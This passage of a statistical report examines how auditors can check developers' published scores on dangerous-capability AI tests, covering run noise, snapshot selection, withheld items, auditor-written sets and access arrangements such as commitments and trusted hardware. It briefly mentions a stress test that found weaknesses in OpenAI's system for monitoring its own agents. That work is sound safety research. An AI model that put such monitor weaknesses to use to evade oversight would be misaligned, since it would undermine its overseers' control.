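| Temperature, 1.0 or 0 | DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 31.4% or 20.4% |
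| Agent software, nano-agent or R2E-Gym | Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% or 34.9% |
| Reasoning effort, low or medium | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 50 OSWorld tasks | 33.6% or 57.6% |

The first two rows come from Bjarnason and colleagues and the third from Aggarwal and colleagues. The size of the effect is hard to predict. Changing the temperature made no significant difference to Devstral-2. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, scored 91.6% on the same 50 tasks at both low and medium reasoning effort. On a harder set, raising the effort from low to medium increased its score from 35.3% to 59.9%.

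Token budgets have a similar effect. In one set of cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses simple agent software to compare results over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, acknowledges that this lowers success rates. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. An auditor who used a different limit from the developer's could therefore get a different score on the sixth task, however many times they reran it.

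Refusals matter especially in dangerous capability tests. If a released model refused a fifth of the items at random, a true score of 60% would become 48%. Anthropic also ran its biology tests of Claude Opus 5 on a version without safeguards, which the public cannot use. An auditor without access to that version would be measuring the safeguards along with the capability.

The model itself can change without notice. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, Lamberti (2026) requested a hosted model by a general name, which pointed to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 142 early runs and to Claude Sonnet 5 afterwards. He found the switch because the software recorded the exact version with every response, and he repeated the early runs on the newer model. An auditor needs the developer's record of the exact version that produced each response.

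A grader's instructions can also shift a score, and instructions that make verdicts more repeatable don't necessarily make them more correct. When Yorke told the judge to return only a verdict, without reasoning first, its verdicts changed between runs on 6% of prompts instead of 21%. But the overall score fell by four points, largely because the judge declared more ties.

An auditor who finds a significant gap should look for differences in set-up before she suspects the developer of misreporting. She can change one setting at a time, and saved transcripts will often show whether the model refused, ran out of tokens or had a faulty tool. But if she copies the developer's set-up exactly, including a prompt that makes the model perform badly, the two scores will match and both will be too low.

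### Scores chosen from several

An honest rerun can also score lower than the published result because the developer picked that result from several, as Anthropic did when it reported the highest score among its snapshots of Claude Opus 5. If five snapshots are equally capable, the highest of their scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above their shared long-run average. That is 6.7 points on a test of 50 items run once each, if the items' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

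If the snapshots share an average of 60%, the developer will therefore report about 67% for the chosen one, and an honest rerun of it will average 60%. With single runs, the gap will rarely be statistically significant, but an auditor who sees it in test after test, always in the same direction, may wrongly suspect misreporting. Ten runs per item would reduce the excess from about 7 points to 2.1. The excess would also be smaller for a model whose scores vary less between runs. With GPT-4.1's run variance, it is 3.8 points on single runs.

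Choosing the highest score suits a rule-out test, where overestimating ability is safer than underestimating it. If the snapshots differ in real ability, part of the top snapshot's lead is genuine. To remove the part due to luck, the developer can choose the snapshot with one set of runs and report its score on a fresh set. If the developer gives the auditor access to every snapshot, the auditor can instead repeat the whole procedure by running them all and taking the highest score.

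Other selection rules also change the result. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, scores each task by the middle of three runs. The model Hy3 has a published score of 9.8%, below the 11.2%, 12.1% and 12.2% from its three rounds. Taking the middle run tends to lower weak models' scores. If a model solves a pass/fail task 20% of the time, the middle of three attempts is a success only 10% of the time. An auditor who averaged her runs would not reproduce the published figure, even with unlimited runs.

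### Ten attempts at one simulated network

Ten runs of a single task give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds, as AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show. The task, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed it in six of ten.

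The success rate doubled from three in ten attempts to six in ten, but this is weak evidence of a real improvement. By Fisher's exact test, if the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint would have needed at least nine successes in its ten attempts for the difference to be significant. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%, AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint, and it allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

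AISI has other evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger. That checkpoint completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at that network, an exact test combining the two networks gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold.

If an outside auditor had gotten six successes in ten attempts where a developer reported three, she could not have concluded that the report was wrong. She could not have confirmed it either, because the 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten attempts is 11% to 60%. More attempts would narrow the interval for the network in "The Last Ones", but they would not establish the success rate for attacks on company networks in general, because "The Last Ones" is a single item.

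## Checking a score when the items are withheld

An auditor who sees only a random sample of the developer's items can still check the score, though less precisely than with the whole set. If the developer picks the items she sees, she learns nothing reliable about the others. If she sees none, she cannot reproduce the score and can only compare it with the model's score on her own items. With 50 items in each set, she could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more, even with unlimited runs.

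### A random sample of the developer's items

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical 50-item test lets the auditor draw 15 items at random and gives her its own results on each. She reruns the 15 items and compares her results with the developer's item by item. Item difficulty cancels out, as it does when she reruns the full set, so the same formula applies with 15 items in place of 50. With ten runs per item by each party, the smallest gap she would detect 80% of the time is about 13 points, compared with 7 for the full set. The normal approximation is rough with so few items, and cut-offs from Student's t distribution raise the smallest detectable gap to about 14 points.

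The developer may share the 15 items but only its overall score of 60%. The gap then also depends on whether her 15 items happen to be easier or harder than the other 35. This error is smaller than it would be for 15 items drawn from an endless domain, and it disappears if she draws all 50. Drawing s of the n items without replacement multiplies the item variance by 1 − s/n, which statisticians call the finite-population correction:

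variance of the gap = (1 − s/n) × item variance / s + run variance × [1/(K₂ × s) + 1/(K₁ × n)]

As before, K₁ is the developer's number of runs per item and K₂ is the auditor's. If the auditor tests 15 of the 50 items and both parties run each of their items ten times, the first term is 0.7 × (1/12)/15 = 0.0039 and the second is 0.0014. The standard error is then 7.3 points and the minimum detectable gap is 20 points. Unlimited runs would reduce that gap only to 17 points.

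The table gives minimum detectable gaps in points, with ten runs per item on each side. The last column is for a developer that misreported its results on five of the 50 items.

| Items drawn from 50 | Item-level results shared | Only the overall score shared | Chance of drawing at least one of five misreported items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 38 | 42% |
| 10 | 16 | 26 | 69% |
| 15 | 13 | 20 | 85% |
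| 25 | 10 | 14 | 97% |
| 50 | 7 | 7 | 100% |

If a model solved 25 of 50 items but the developer marked five failures as successes, the reported score of 30 is 10 percentage points too high. A reviewer who checks ten random items will miss all five false marks with probability (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36)/(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46), or 31%, and so has a 69% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% requires checking 22 items. If only one result is false, a check of ten items has just a 20% chance of including it.

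An auditor who draws a misreported item will catch it only if she can recognise that it was misreported. That is easy if the developer gives her the model's saved answers to regrade. A rerun is weaker evidence. If the model's chances of solving each item are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third of the results would change on average between two honest single runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports an example from the top tier of FrontierMath, the research organisation's benchmark of very hard and mostly private mathematics problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the tier's 48 problems in each of two runs with different software, but it solved only four of them both times.

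A sample can also reveal faulty items. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The benchmark has 338 problems, twelve of which are public. A random sample of twelve problems before the update would have included at least one with an error more than 99% of the time, though finding the error might have required a mathematician.

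These calculations hold only if the developer fixes its item-level results before it learns which items the auditor will draw. Otherwise it could correct the false marks on those items and leave the rest. The developer also has to accept that a random draw may include the most hazardous items. If it withholds five of them from everyone and lets the auditor sample from the other 45, she can still bound the overall score, because five of 50 items can account for at most 10 percentage points. Each audit may also use up part of the test. If items leak into training data once outsiders have seen them, three audits of 15 fresh items each would leave five unseen.

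### Items that the developer chooses

Developers that release some items usually choose which ones. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), a test of AI agents on tracking pathogens from genetic data, publishes example tasks but restricts access to the full set for biosecurity reasons. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing at least one example question from a private test. They point out that outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's 33 bioweapons questions require simple facts or something harder. One example helps a reader judge what a test measures, but the reader cannot use it to check the score.

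Suppose the developer of the 50-item test releases the 15 least hazardous items. The model solves 12 of these (80%) and 18 of the other 35 (51%), so the reported 60% is correct. An auditor who reruns the 15 items gets about 80%. The difference from the full score is the share of items withheld times the gap between the two groups:

0.7 × (80% − 51.4%) = 20 points

This formula does not contain the number of items, so she would still get 80% if the test had 500 items and the developer released the 150 least hazardous, with the same pattern of results. The Wilson interval for 12 out of 15 is 55% to 93%, which includes the true 60%. For 120 out of 150 it is 73% to 86%, which excludes the true score, so the larger release would make her more confident that an honest developer had misreported.

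A dishonest developer would pass the same check. If the model had solved 30 of the 35 withheld items, its score on all 50 would be 84%, above an 80% danger threshold, but the checker's results on the 15 released items would be the same. Without an assumption about the withheld items, the checker can conclude from 12 successes on the released items only that the full score is between 24% and 94%.

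A reader cannot easily correct for the choice of public items, because the direction of the bias varies from test to test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of interactive puzzles, has 25 public environments that its designers deliberately made easier than the private ones. The private environments also use game mechanics that the public set does not fully represent. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of Australian clinical policy, the public items were harder, with models averaging 68.3% on the 30 public items and 72.0% on the 112 withheld ones. Hazardous items could be harder because they require rarer expertise, or easier because a model's training data covers notorious cases more than obscure ones.

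### A new set written by the auditor

An auditor who sees no items can write her own. The developer's items and hers are then two separate samples from the domain, so the variances of the two scores add, as Miller notes. If the developer has n₁ items and she has n₂, and both run each item K times,

variance of the gap = (item variance + run variance / K) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 50 items and one run each, the minimum detectable gap is 28 points, the same as between two models when only their averages are known. The table shows how this gap changes as her set grows and the developer's stays at 50 items.

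| Auditor's items | One run each | Ten runs each | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 | 18 | 16 |
| 100 | 24 | 15 | 14 |
| 200 | 22 | 14 | 13 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 13 | 11 |

The bottom row gives the smallest gap an auditor could reliably detect with unlimited items and runs. The auditor would know the domain score exactly, but the developer's 50 items would still be a chance sample of the domain. This minimum is 11 points if the developer has run its items many times and 20 if it ran them once. The 11-point figure rises for a model that passes some items nearly every time and fails the rest nearly every time. With unlimited runs and the item variance measured for GPT-4.1 on programming problems (0.188), the minimum is 17 points, and comparing two sets of 50 items would reliably show only gaps of 24 points or more.

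Results on other items cannot verify the fixed-set score itself. If the domain score is 60%, chance in the selection of items alone can easily give a 50-item set a fixed-set score anywhere from 52% to 68%. A developer could therefore falsely report 60% when its model would average 67% on the withheld items, and no result on other items could show that the report was false.

On single runs, the auditor's result would have to be very different from the developer's before she could question the report. If the model solves 20 of her 50 items (40%), Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.07 against the developer's 30. The difference becomes significant if the model solves only 19.

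OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in its top tier, with their solutions, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI can see and 55% of the others, and that this difference is not statistically significant. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.07, though the ordinary normal formula would give 0.03. So even a gap of 30 points between two sets of this size is ambiguous. The gap is also in the opposite direction from what we would expect if OpenAI's access had inflated the score. In the easier tiers, where OpenAI has the solutions to 237 problems and lacks them for 53, the model solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. That gap would have needed to be about 15 points to be significant.

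### Estimating the difference in difficulty

The figures so far assume that both sets of items come from the same domain. The auditor's writers may understand the subject differently from the developer's, or write harder questions. A set that is 10 points harder produces the same gap as a reported score that is 10 points too high, and adding items doesn't help distinguish the two.

An auditor can use other models to adjust for the difference in difficulty between her items and the developer's, a method educational testers call linking. Suppose several reference models average 52% on the developer's items and 45% on hers. Her set is about 7 points harder for them, so if a model's reported score of 60% on the developer's set is accurate, she should expect it to score about 53% on hers.

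The error of the corrected gap depends on how similarly the models find the items hard. Let R be the number of reference models and c the correlation between any two models' chances of success across items. If every model has the same item variance and run variance, the variance of the corrected gap is

[(1 − c) × item variance + run variance / K] × (1 + 1/R) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 50 items in each set and ten runs per item, the minimum detectable gap is 18 points without reference models. Five reference models reduce it to 15 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 11 points at 0.8. A single reference model at a correlation of 0.5 makes the comparison slightly noisier, raising the gap to 19 points, but still removes a systematic difference in difficulty. With one run per item, the minimum detectable gap is 28 points even with five reference models at a correlation of 0.5, because run-to-run noise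 outweighs the gain from using them.

*AusClinBench* allows a rough check on real data. Its 28 models scored 3.8 points lower on average on the public items than on the withheld ones, with an interval of 1.5 to 6.3 points. For 28 models, that interval implies that the gap between the two scores had a standard deviation of about 6.5 points across models, which is consistent with seven of them doing better on the public items. An auditor could therefore estimate the average gap to within about 2.5 points, but a new model's gap could easily differ from that average by 13 points. Adding reference models would improve only the estimate of the average.

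The choice of reference models matters too. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public half, Anthropic's 4.8 and open-source models 3.8. One model, Kimi K2.5, scored 0.8 points lower. The paper treats these gaps as a reason to investigate further, not as evidence that models had seen the public tasks. An auditor who corrected an OpenAI model's score using open-source reference models would be wrong by about five points.

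The auditor cannot run anything on the withheld items, so she has to take the reference models' scores on them from the developer, and developers often publish these in their system cards. She can run the reference models on her own set if they are still available. But if the developer's grader scores every model 10 points too high, the correction adjusts for those points as if the withheld items were easier. Linking can reveal an error that affects only the new model, but not one that affects every model equally.

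Some test builders try to avoid the problem by matching new items to the old ones in difficulty, but this can introduce its own bias. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by repeating the original procedure on 10,000 new pictures. To match the two sets, the builders measured how often human annotators agreed that a picture fitted its label. Models still did 11 to 14 points worse on the new pictures.

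*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of this drop to the matching. The builders had used about ten annotators per picture, so each agreement rate was a noisy estimate. The pool of new candidates contained more unclear pictures than ImageNet did, and some of those got a high rate by luck and entered the new set as matches for clear ones. Engstrom and colleagues measured the rates again with 40 annotators per picture. The new pictures, which had looked slightly clearer than the old ones in the original measurement (73% agreement against 71%), were now less clear (80.7% against 85.2%). After correcting for the bias, the researchers could not explain 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.

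An auditor who picks from a pool of draft items by testing them on a reference model would make the same mistake. Suppose the reference model would average 67% on the developer's items and 50% on her drafts, and she selects drafts so that its observed results match those on the developer's items. Under a simple statistical model from the paper by Engstrom and colleagues, the reference model's true average on her final set will be 56% if she matches on one run per item and 64% if she matches on ten. She should therefore run the reference model again on the selected items and use only the new results to estimate the difference in difficulty.

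### How far rebuilt tests have differed

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) carried out what is probably the most careful rebuilding of a language-model test, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems, and compared models' scores on the two sets. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8k problems word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. A comparison of two 50-item sets could not reliably detect a real difference of 8 points.

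Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways that the new problems were no harder than GSM8k's. Annotators who had to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Two models from before GSM8k's publication, which could not have trained on it, scored about the same on both sets. Fourteen people under time pressure solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. This last check is imprecise. If the published margins are the spread between annotators, the interval for the difference runs from about half a problem fewer solved on the new set to one problem more, so the new set could have been 12% harder for people or 27% easier. The old models are the more useful check for an auditor, because a model that predates both sets is a good reference.

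Larger drops are harder to interpret. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collected recent programming tasks of the same type as those in the public benchmark SWE-bench. With identical settings, the best agent result was 43.2% on the old tasks and 19.25% on the new ones. The paper suggests that developers may have tuned their agents to SWE-bench. Within the new set, agents solved 23.0% of the tasks from software projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.9% of those from other projects. Familiarity with the projects therefore seems to explain only about four points of the 24-point drop. The rest could come from exposure to the old tasks or from the new tasks being harder.

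*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of 20 models, some of which scored up to 16 points higher on public tasks than on matched private ones. The two sets had passed formal similarity checks, but according to the paper, a difference in difficulty could still plausibly explain part of the gap.

Public and private scores can agree closely when the designers calibrate the sets in advance. ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, has public and private sets that are meant to be comparable. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reports that his system solved 76.1% of the public set in his own test and 72.9% of a private set in the official test. He advises caution in comparing the two scores, and the private run also cost about twice as much per task.

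*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) was designed with 731 public programming problems and 858 private ones that mirror them but come from different software projects, so that its designers can later test whether models have overfitted to the public set. Even with sets this large, the minimum detectable gap between a model's public and private scores is 7 points if it attempts each problem once and scores near 50%. The minimum is higher if the model tends to pass or fail problems from the same project together.

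Sometimes a gap between two scores can't be explained because too many things changed between the tests. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, but in April 2025 Epoch measured about 10%. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of the model, and the benchmark had also changed between the two tests.

### Whether new items are the better check

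Some would object that an auditor does not need the developer's items, because the domain score is what matters for risk and new items measure it directly. New items also avoid problems that a rerun would repeat, such as errors in the answer key and answers that the model has memorised.

An auditor with 50 items of her own can make the safety decision without knowing the developer's score. If the model solves 34 or fewer, she can place it below an 80% danger threshold. If the two scores agree, she can also combine them. For example, if the model solved 30 of the developer's 50 items and 28 of hers, the combined interval would be 48% to 67%, compared with 46% to 72% from the developer's set alone. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* adds a reason to prefer a second author. A score of 60% on a standard set of questions predicts the score on other questions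 from that set, but real tasks do not come from such sets. Two sets that different people wrote independently probably cover more of the real tasks than two samples from the same writers.

New items can show that a model is weaker than its reported scores suggest, even when a rerun of the developer's benchmarks would reproduce those scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) first reproduced the developer's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on one public benchmark to check its own set-up. It then ran a suite of tests that it had fixed in advance, including two that were not public. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's suite it was level with one released eight months earlier. CAISI did not find that DeepSeek had misreported anything, but the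 developer's choice of benchmarks had made the model look stronger than it was on a wider range of tasks.

Z.ai placed its model GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8 on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test. If the published margins are standard errors, the interval for the 19-point gap runs from 7 to 31 points, so GLM-5.2 is almost certainly the weaker model on this test. But CAISI also measured a 12-point gap between them on the public SWE-bench Verified. The two gaps differ by 7 points with a standard error of 6.5, which is too small a difference to show that exposure to the public items helped GLM-5.2.

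The objection fails when the question is whether the developer told the truth. A regulator who relies on a reported score needs to know that the developer ran the test as described and counted correctly. An auditor who tests the model on new items can detect only very large errors in that score. If a developer reported 70% for a model that averages 80% on its test, an auditor with 50 items of her own would probably not notice.

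New items also cost far more. SecureBio estimates that a new set of 50 costs tens of thousands of dollars or more. Someone also has to keep this second collection of hazardous questions secret. With ten runs per item, the new set would let an auditor detect a gap of 18 points at best. A random sample of 15 of the developer's own items, with the developer's results on each, would let her detect a gap of 13 points and cost nothing to write. An auditor who wants to verify the report should therefore ask for a random sample first, and spend money on new items when she doubts that the developer's test measures the right thing.

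## Access arrangements that let auditors check hazardous tests

A developer can keep hazardous items from the public and still let someone outside the company check the score. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Arrangement | Who sees the items | Noise it removes | Whom readers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on the developer's premises | The developer and the auditor | Item difficulty, as in any rerun; extra runs reduce the rest | The developer, about which model is running |
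| A third party owns the test and runs it | The third party, though the developer's servers receive the questions | Differences in items and set-up between models | The third party, and each developer about its model |
| Item-level results under coded labels | Nobody new | Item difficulty that the compared models share | Whoever ran and graded the test |
| Cryptographic commitment before testing | The developer, and the auditor for the items she draws | None, but the developer can't change items or results later | The developer, about the items she does not draw |
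| Sealed hardware or cryptographic proof | Only the party that wrote them | Item difficulty, as in any rerun | The chip maker, or the proof software |

### Inspection on the developer's premises

An auditor working in the developer's offices could read all 50 items of the hypothetical test, regrade the saved answers and rerun the model without any copy of the test leaving the building. She might also notice a wrong answer key, which nobody could detect from the score of 30 out of 50 alone. But because the model runs on the developer's computers, she has to trust the developer that she is testing the model named in the report.

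When the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final model, the model's raw reasoning, a set-up guide for outside assessors, and a "railfree" version of the model without safety filters or refusals. The list contains no test items, and METR used its own suite of software tasks. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

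METR thinks developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence. But a developer's right to approve the findings can distort the public record even if the developer never changes a word. Suppose a reported score is false, each of five auditors has a 50% chance of missing this, and the developer approves only favourable reports. Readers will then see at least one favourable report 97% of the time. Announcing each audit before it starts would let readers count the unpublished reports. METR disclosed OpenAI's condition at the top of its post, so readers can at least allow for it.

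Access terms vary between engagements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than it had in its earlier external evaluations. The report covered the risks of AI agents inside those companies.

Auditors may soon get more access. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to embedded outside evaluators and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. Evaluators working inside a company would be well placed to inspect its tests. But the work METR lists for October and November 2026 is on other subjects. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses.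 METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on automated research and on misalignment.

METR describes none of this work as a check on dangerous capability test scores. Whether or not it counts towards the September pledges, the work does not establish that embedded evaluators will see test items. An embedded evaluator who has to write her own 50 items can still detect only gaps of about 16 points or more. The pledges would help with reported scores only if the companies explicitly promised access to the items.

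### A third party that owns the test

SecureBio keeps some of its biological tests private and runs them itself on models from several developers. In its published principles, SecureBio says that it does not share solutions to these tests with the developers and forbids them to train on any part of its tests. It reports only overall scores so that developers cannot tell which questions to work on. It also shares its holdout sets with nobody outside the organization and regularly checks whether models do worse on them than on the other questions.

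When one team tests every model on the same questions, the choice of questions favours a model only if it happens to suit that model's strengths. The team also chooses the software, settings and grader for every model, which avoids differences between teams' choices that can affect scores by more than the noise.

Suppose SecureBio held out a quarter of a 96-question test and ran every question ten times. If question difficulty were uniformly distributed, the holdout check could reliably detect only a gap of about 21 points or more between a single model's scores on the held-out questions and the rest. SecureBio can also use other developers' models for comparison. Five such models would lower the detectable gap to about 13 points, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between models in which questions they find hard. A developer who tests only its own models cannot make this correction as effectively,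 because all of them may have seen the same leaked material.

Readers must trust SecureBio instead of the developer for the questions and the grading. SecureBio asks some companies to pay for an assessment, discloses whether they did, and accepts no funding that depends on the results. Developers may flag confidential business information for redaction, but SecureBio does not let them remove unfavourable findings. These rules follow AEF-1, a standard SecureBio helped write with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum.

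Outside testers still rely on the developer to identify the model they are testing. SecureBio describes the version of GPT-5.6 Sol behind its main results as one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". A tester can record which model name it requested but cannot see what OpenAI's servers ran.

### What the World-Class Bio scores support

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored 68% on World-Class Bio, about nine points above GPT-5.5, with at least ten runs per question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the exact scores as 68.3% and 59.7%. The test consists of open questions about biology known to only a handful of specialists. It had 96 questions, according to SecureBio's earlier report on GPT-5.5.

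That earlier report gives a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 a score of 53.2% ± 0.6% but doesn't define the margin. The margin is too small to include chance in the choice of questions, unless the model found all 96 almost equally hard. If it is a standard error over ten runs and each answer is right or wrong, the run variance is about 0.035, a fifth of what it would be if the model's success probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The item variance would then be about 0.2, more than twice its value under that even spread.

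The next table gives 95% intervals, in points, for the 8.6-point gap with 96 questions and ten runs each. The last column uses the run variance of 0.035 for both models.

| What the comparison is about | Uniform difficulty | Steadier models |
|---|---|---|
| These 96 questions only | 4.9 to 12.3 | 6.9 to 10.3 |
| The wider subject, paired, correlation 0.8 | 3.4 to 13.8 | 2.8 to 14.4 |
| The wider subject, paired, correlation 0.5 | 1.8 to 15.4 | −0.4 to 17.6 |
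| The wider subject, averages only | −0.3 to 17.5 | −4.0 to 21.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly better than GPT-5.5 on these 96 questions. It is probably better at rare biological knowledge in general, but a reader who has only the two averages cannot establish that at the 5% level. SecureBio has the results for each question, so it can establish this if the two models score low on much the same questions. If the rubric awards partial credit, all these intervals are somewhat too wide.

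The size of the improvement is less certain because SecureBio's two assessments gave GPT-5.5 different scores, 53.2% for the pre-release version and 59.7% later. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 15 points over the earlier score but nine over the later one. With so many runs, run-to-run noise cannot explain the 6.5-point difference. Refusals don't fully explain it either, because the earlier version refused 4.9% of the questions, and counting every refusal as a correct answer would raise its score only to 58.1%. OpenAI may have improved the model before release, or SecureBio may have changed the questions, grader or software.

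Another undefined margin makes it unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of about five points over GPT-5.2 Pro on World-Class Bio is significant. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% ± 3.8% on the questions it did not refuse. If the 3.8 is a standard error, the lead is 1.3 standard errors, which would be unremarkable even if both models answered the same questions. If it is the half-width of a 95% interval, the lead is about 2.6 standard errors, which would be significant.

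On the VCT, GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 53.5%, against 52.0% for the pre-release version of GPT-5.5. This is the highest score SecureBio has recorded on the test, but the 1.5-point difference is very weak evidence of greater skill in virology. Even with unlimited runs and a paired analysis, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.6 points when generalizing from the test's questions to virology as a whole.

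SecureBio's agent tests have far fewer items. In the GPT-5.5 report, one had three tasks and another had nine, most of which the model often refused. Even with ten runs of each task, a three-task test estimates the wider skill with a standard error of about 18 points. SecureBio called these results less conclusive than those from the question sets.

The virology scores also offer a rare outside check on a developer's own figure. OpenAI ran 350 virology questions from SecureBio and reported 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while SecureBio got 53.5% on the 322 questions of the VCT. The two sets presumably overlap heavily. If OpenAI ran each question once, the run-to-run standard error of the gap is about 2.3 points, assuming all questions are equally hard, so chance could easily explain the two-point gap. With more runs, chance would be a less likely explanation, but the 28 extra questions could still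 account for the gap if the model scored 25 points higher on them than on the rest. The comparison would have exposed an error of ten points.

### Item-level results under coded labels

A test owner could help readers compare models without revealing the questions by giving each question a random code and publishing every model's results by code, such as "seven of ten runs correct on question K7". Anyone could then calculate the run variance, the item variance and the correlation between models. If the owner also marked which questions share a protocol, readers could correct for grouping.

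The codes do not fully protect the correct answers, because a developer can store the questions that reach its servers and its model's responses. If the model chose one answer in seven runs and another in three, and only one coded question has seven correct answers, the developer can match the two and learn which answer is right. Ten runs allow only 11 possible counts, so many of the 96 questions will share a count. But three models from the same developer allow 1,331 combinations of counts, so many questions would have a unique combination.

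This is a good argument for SecureBio's rule of publishing only overall figures. The standard error of a paired gap is also an overall figure, so SecureBio could publish it under that rule. Giving it beside "nine points above GPT-5.5" would replace the last three rows of the table above and disclose almost nothing about any question. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement could receive the full coded results and check the calculation.

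### Commitments, sealed hardware and proofs

A cryptographic commitment can guarantee that the developer fixes its results before it learns which items the auditor will draw. Before the test, the developer runs each item, its answer and a long random number through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprints. After the test, it does the same with the model's answers and the grades. Nobody has a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint or find another that matches it.

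The auditor then draws her 15 items, and the developer hands over the files behind those 15 fingerprints. She recomputes each fingerprint to check whether the file has changed. The random number is essential because without it, anyone could compute the fingerprints of "correct" and "incorrect" and read off every grade.

The auditor can catch a false mark only by drawing that item and regrading it, because a commitment does not guarantee that the committed material is true. A developer could also commit to several versions or runs of a test and later open only the most convenient one. It should therefore publish one numbered list covering every version and run. The list can also include the danger threshold, so that the developer cannot choose it after seeing the score.

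A trusted execution environment is a processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted, even from the machine's owner, and signs a statement of which program it ran. The developer loads the model, the auditor or test owner loads the items, and only the score comes out, so neither side has to show its secrets to the other. An auditor could rerun all 50 withheld items as often as she liked and reduce the error as far as she could with open access. She would have to trust the chip maker, and someone would have to inspect the program to check that it doesn't leak items through its output.

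A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The developer commits to the model and the items, runs the test, and produces a proof that the model's answers to those items earned the reported score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or the items. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the test, which is a serious obstacle for a large model that reasons at length but much less of one for a small model that answers multiple-choice questions.

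Neither method is a complete audit. Both can confirm that the developer ran a program correctly on certain items, but neither corrects badly written items. Neither method covers tests that experts grade by hand, like Anthropic's 33 bioweapons questions, unless a program takes over the grading. Tasks in which the model searches the live internet are also excluded, since the proof cannot cover what other computers send back. The developer must also fix the random seeds in advance, or it could run the items several times and prove only the best result.

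METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through an ordinary API. For evaluators in that position, a signed statement identifying the model could be the most useful part of this technology, because it would confirm which model answered. The statement does not require access to the test items.

### What model reports disclose

Most readers have access only to the model report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such a report should contain for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria. A report gets a full point, half a point or no points for each criterion.

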